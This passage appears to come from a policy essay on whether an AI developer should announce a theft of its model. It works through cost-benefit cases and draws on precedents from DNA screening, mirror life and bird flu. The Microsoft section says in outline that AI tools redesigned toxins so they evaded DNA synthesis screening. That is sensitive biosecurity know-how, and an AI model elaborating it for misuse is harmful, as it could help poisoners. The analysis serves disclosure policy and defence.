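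**A state steals an advertised model.** The state probably wants the model for spying or research, so there is only a 5 percent chance that it attacks ordinary organisations. If it did, the damage could be large, and basic precautions would prevent only a fifth of it. The state is unlikely to sell copies, and criminals learn little from its success about whether they could break in themselves. The announcement does slightly more good than harm.

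If the chance of attack is below about 1.2 percent, perhaps because the state wants the stolen model only to improve its own model, the announcement instead does slightly more harm than good. Either way, the announcement's effect is small compared with the possible damage from the theft, because an announcement does little to stop a state.

**Criminals steal a secret model, and the developer has not closed the route.** This is the running example, but it also assumes that the thief is a criminal group. The earlier chain calculation gives 0.5 extra holders for a thief who keeps the files private. Each extra holder has a one-in-five chance of doing $20 million of harm, which averages $4 million per holder.

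The main harm an announcement can do is prompt a second theft. In the earlier Bayes calculation, news of an unexplained theft raised a criminal group's estimate of its chance of success to 14 percent. If that estimate is accurate and there is about a one-in-three chance that the news prompts such a group to try, the chance of a second theft rises by roughly 5 percentage points. The second thief would do as much harm on average as the first, $150 million (30 percent of $500 million).

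Announcing the theft immediately does more harm than good unless the developer can keep the extra chance of a second theft below about 1.2 percentage points.

**Somebody has already posted the files online.** Attacks are then almost certain. The expected loss is about $240 million, with $150 million from the thief and roughly $90 million from other groups that would get the files even without an announcement. More defenders act because the danger is easier to see. Of 1,000 criminal groups, 950 would hear about the files from forums or newspapers anyway, so the announcement accounts for only 5 percent of the 22.5 groups expected to get a working copy.

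The result here depends mainly on how many groups hear of the theft only because of the announcement. If more than about 125 in every 1,000 do, the announcement does more harm than good. The earlier chain calculation assumed 200, which would raise the cost to $18.75 million, well above the benefit. A developer that finds its files on an obscure forum can't assume that every criminal has seen them. It might do better to get the files taken down quietly first, and announce the theft once word has spread among criminals but not among clinics.

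In all three cases the announcement prevents only a small part of the harm. If one defender in 20 acts and avoids half its losses, the total loss falls by 2.5 percent. Such an announcement is worthwhile only if it adds less than 2.5 percent to the harm that would have happened without it.

### Models that could help cause a catastrophe

The comparison looks different for a model that could help somebody start a pandemic. Suppose that the thief and any extra holder each have the same small chance, *c*, of causing a catastrophe that costs *H*. Leaving aside further break-ins, the announcement is worthwhile if:

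*c* × *H* × *s* × *r* > *n* × *c* × *H*

Dividing both sides by *c* × *H* leaves *s* × *r* > *n*. The size of the catastrophe cancels out because it affects both sides equally. The result depends on whether defenders can do anything. If one defender in 50 acts and reduces its risk by 5 percent, *s* × *r* is 0.001. A one-in-1,000 chance that the announcement creates another holder would then cancel the whole benefit.

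Lewis and colleagues suggest that raising the alarm may need a stronger justification when the worst case threatens civilisation. In this calculation, it needs one because the defences are weak, not only because the disaster would be large. A clinic can do little in advance against a new pathogen, and DNA synthesis firms, which can do more, don't need a public announcement.

The inequality also assumes that an extra holder is no more dangerous than the thief. If the thief is a state that fears retaliation and the extra holder is a terrorist group that doesn't, the case against announcing is stronger.

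### Closing the route first

The developer can change some of these inputs before announcing the theft. Suppose the developer in the second case repairs its defences and cuts the extra chance of a second theft from 5 percentage points to 0.5. The cost of announcing then falls from $9.5 million to $2.75 million, so the announcement does $1 million more good than harm.

If the benefit is spread evenly over 26 weeks, waiting four weeks for the repair loses about $0.6 million of it, much less than the $6.75 million that the repair saves. If the developer can't find the intruder's route quickly, it could at least move the weights of its other models to machines that the intruder could not have reached.

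*Publish Your Threat Models!* (2025) makes a similar argument about threat models, which are documents that describe how somebody might attack a system. Companies often fear that publishing them would help attackers. According to the paper, if a threat model would help an attacker, there is probably a real weakness, and the company should fix it rather than hide it. Dedicated attackers, the paper adds, "create their own roadmaps" anyway. This argument supports repairing the developer's defences before an announcement, but it doesn't apply to the stolen copy, which the developer can't repair.

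A developer could always find one more thing to fix before announcing the theft, especially if the announcement would embarrass it. Arora, Telang and Xu's model suggests that somebody else should set the deadline. For example, a government agency that received a confidential report could give the developer 30 days, and extend the deadline only if the developer showed that the route used to steal the model was still open.

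The developer should announce the theft before the deadline if the situation changes, for example if the thief starts attacking people or offers the model for sale on a forum that many criminals read. Each day of silence then harms defenders more and hides less from criminals. It therefore makes sense for the developer to prepare an announcement as soon as it discovers the theft, even if it might never publish it.

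### Telling key defenders shortly before the public

The makers of security products and widely used software can protect many small defenders at once. If they hear about the theft a few days before the public does, they can have updates ready for the announcement. This raises *r*, because a clinic that reads the news can then install those updates the same day.

The warning period has to be short. When 100 people know, the chance of a leak is about 4 percent over three days and 34 percent over four weeks, based on the earlier rate of about 10 percent a week. Three days is not long enough to fix many flaws, but might be enough to tighten default settings, add monitoring and prepare staff for customers' questions.

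The developer could also use its own copy of the model to search a few software makers' programs for flaws, and report what it finds to them much earlier, as security researchers routinely do. It wouldn't have to mention the theft, because the software makers don't need to know why it was looking.

### Microsoft and the gap in DNA screening

Microsoft's researchers privately warned DNA synthesis firms as one stage of a longer disclosure. These firms screen orders for the genes of known toxins and pathogens. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used freely available AI tools to redesign ricin, a poison. They changed the protein's sequence while trying to preserve its structure and the parts that make it toxic, which Horvitz compares to paraphrasing a sentence.

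The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that the researchers sent sequences to four DNA companies, and nearly all the potentially harmful ones passed the screening. That October, they took a paper about the result to an AI safety workshop. Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, held up the paper and told them they probably didn't want to distribute it.

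The researchers then had to decide whom to tell. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes a rule they worked out with Jacob Beal, a scientist at RTX BBN Technologies, which makes screening software. The team might as well tell anyone who had the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours. Beal said there was "no point in trying to erect a door" behind somebody already in the room, though he saw no reason to leave one open for people outside. Shevlane and Dafoe reason the same way when they ask whether people would get the knowledge anyway.

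For ten months the team worked confidentially with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers to test and improve the screening software. Horvitz explains in Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025) that they followed the practice of keeping a software flaw confidential until a patch is in use. They delayed public disclosure until the protective measures were "in place and widely adopted".

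The researchers generated more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. GlobalSpec reports that the updated software still missed 3 percent of the most dangerous sequences. Nobody made the proteins in a laboratory, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic.

The researchers released a preliminary paper, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues), in December 2024, about 14 months after the discovery. *Science* published the main paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, in October 2025.

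Even after the repair, according to The Tech, the team spent weeks discussing with government agencies and biosecurity experts what to publish. Some wanted to publish everything so that other scientists could repeat and build on the work, while others feared giving instructions to would-be poisoners.

The team decided to publish the paper but restrict the sensitive data and code. Scientists who want access must apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, and give their identity, employer and purpose. Experts review each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. The data and code are sorted into several tiers by how dangerous they are. IBBIS can release material when the risk falls, and Microsoft gave it an endowment to keep the system running.

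Microsoft could wait because nobody was known to be exploiting the gap, and because the DNA companies could reduce the danger themselves. After a model theft, the thief already has the model, and the people at risk include thousands of clinics that nobody has warned. If a developer waited 14 months, free models might have caught up by the time it announced the theft, making the warning almost useless.

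The tiers would be easier to copy. A developer could tell everyone about the theft but share evidence of how the intruder got in only with security staff whose identity it had checked, such as those at rival developers. Microsoft's researchers also went public while the software still missed some sequences, so a developer does not need to wait until every repair is perfect.

### The public warning about mirror life

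The scientists who warned about mirror life could not list everyone they needed to reach. The molecules of all known life have a particular handedness. Proteins, for instance, are made of left-handed amino acids, while DNA and RNA are made of right-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium's molecules would have the opposite handedness.

A bacterium made of mirror-image molecules might spread dangerously because immune systems often recognise germs by the shape of their molecules. It might also escape the viruses that normally kill bacteria. On 12 December 2024, the synthetic biologist Katarzyna Adamala and 37 colleagues published *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* in *Science*, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. They argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and that funders should refuse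 to support attempts.

The authors gave two reasons for raising the matter publicly when they did. First, some researchers, at one time including Adamala, had already begun working towards mirror life out of curiosity and for its possible uses. These researchers meant no harm and might stop if they understood the danger, but more could start at any university. Second, the authors thought that creating mirror life was at least a decade away and would take large investments and major technical advances, so there was time to prevent the danger. They wanted scientists, funders, governments and the public to discuss how.

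The warning about mirror bacteria was a potential attention hazard, since anyone who wanted a terrible weapon could learn from it where to look. But no terrorist group could make a mirror bacterium in 2024, and magazines had discussed the danger since at least 2010. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, few attackers could apply the knowledge, while many well-meaning scientists could act on it by choosing a different project.

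International meetings on mirror life followed in 2025, so the warning started the discussion its authors wanted. Some researchers thought the danger was too distant or uncertain to justify limits on their work. Nobody can yet say whether the publicity has also interested a government or group that might misuse the idea, and the answer may not be clear for many years.

The mirror-life warning supports a public announcement when the people who need to act are numerous and unknown, such as clinics and volunteer software projects. But a stolen model already works, whereas mirror bacteria don't exist. The precedent therefore fits best when the thief keeps the files private, because other criminals who hear about the model still can't use it. It is a much weaker guide when anyone can download the files.

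### Whether a vague announcement warns anybody

A developer can make an announcement less harmful by leaving out how the thief got in and what the model does best. One objection is that the announcement would then give defenders nothing useful.

An announcement can describe precautions precisely while giving few details about the model, much as FireEye told people which flaws to fix first. A clinic can install updates and disconnect old equipment without knowing which programs the model attacks most successfully.

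The table below compares four possible notices in the second case, after the developer has closed the route. The numbers are again illustrative, and amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Notice | Share who act | Benefit | Extra holders | Cost | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the ability, no instructions | 2% | 1.50 | 0.5 | 2.75 | −1.25 |
| Withholds the ability, no instructions | 1% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.75 | −1.00 |
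| Names the ability, gives instructions | 5% | 3.75 | 0.5 | 2.75 | +1.00 |
| Withholds the ability, gives instructions | 4% | 3.00 | 0.25 | 1.75 | +1.25 |

A vague notice without instructions does more harm than good here, as the objection claims. When the notice includes instructions, not naming the model's ability works slightly better than naming it, because it halves the number of extra holders and discourages only a few defenders from acting. If it discourages so many that fewer than about 3.7 percent of defenders act, naming the ability is better.

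A technician may need a convincing reason to persuade a manager to disconnect a records system, so an announcement that doesn't say what the stolen model can do could discourage quite a few people from taking precautions. A government agency could help by confirming that it has seen the evidence and considers the precautions necessary. People would then have to trust the agency, but they would not need to know exactly what the model can do.

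A vague announcement can also attract attention. Journalists will want to know what the stolen model does, and former employees may tell them. Lewis and colleagues warn that late attempts to keep information secret can backfire, because a public argument about whether to release something tells bad actors which methods experts consider dangerous. One of their cases began in 2011, after scientists had made a bird flu virus that could spread between mammals. An American advisory board recommended against publishing the papers, and governments and the World Health Organization joined the dispute. A developer should therefore agree with officials on what to withhold before it announces the theft, and everyone involved should give reporters the same answers.

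Sometimes defenders can't protect themselves unless they know what the stolen model can do. If it can convincingly imitate a familiar voice, an accounts clerk needs to know not to trust a caller just because they recognize the voice. A general instruction to install updates would not help. Criminals have used AI to imitate voices for years, so naming this ability gives them little new information. The developer can still leave out anything that would help a criminal but not the clerk, such as which bank's security checks the model fooled most often in tests.
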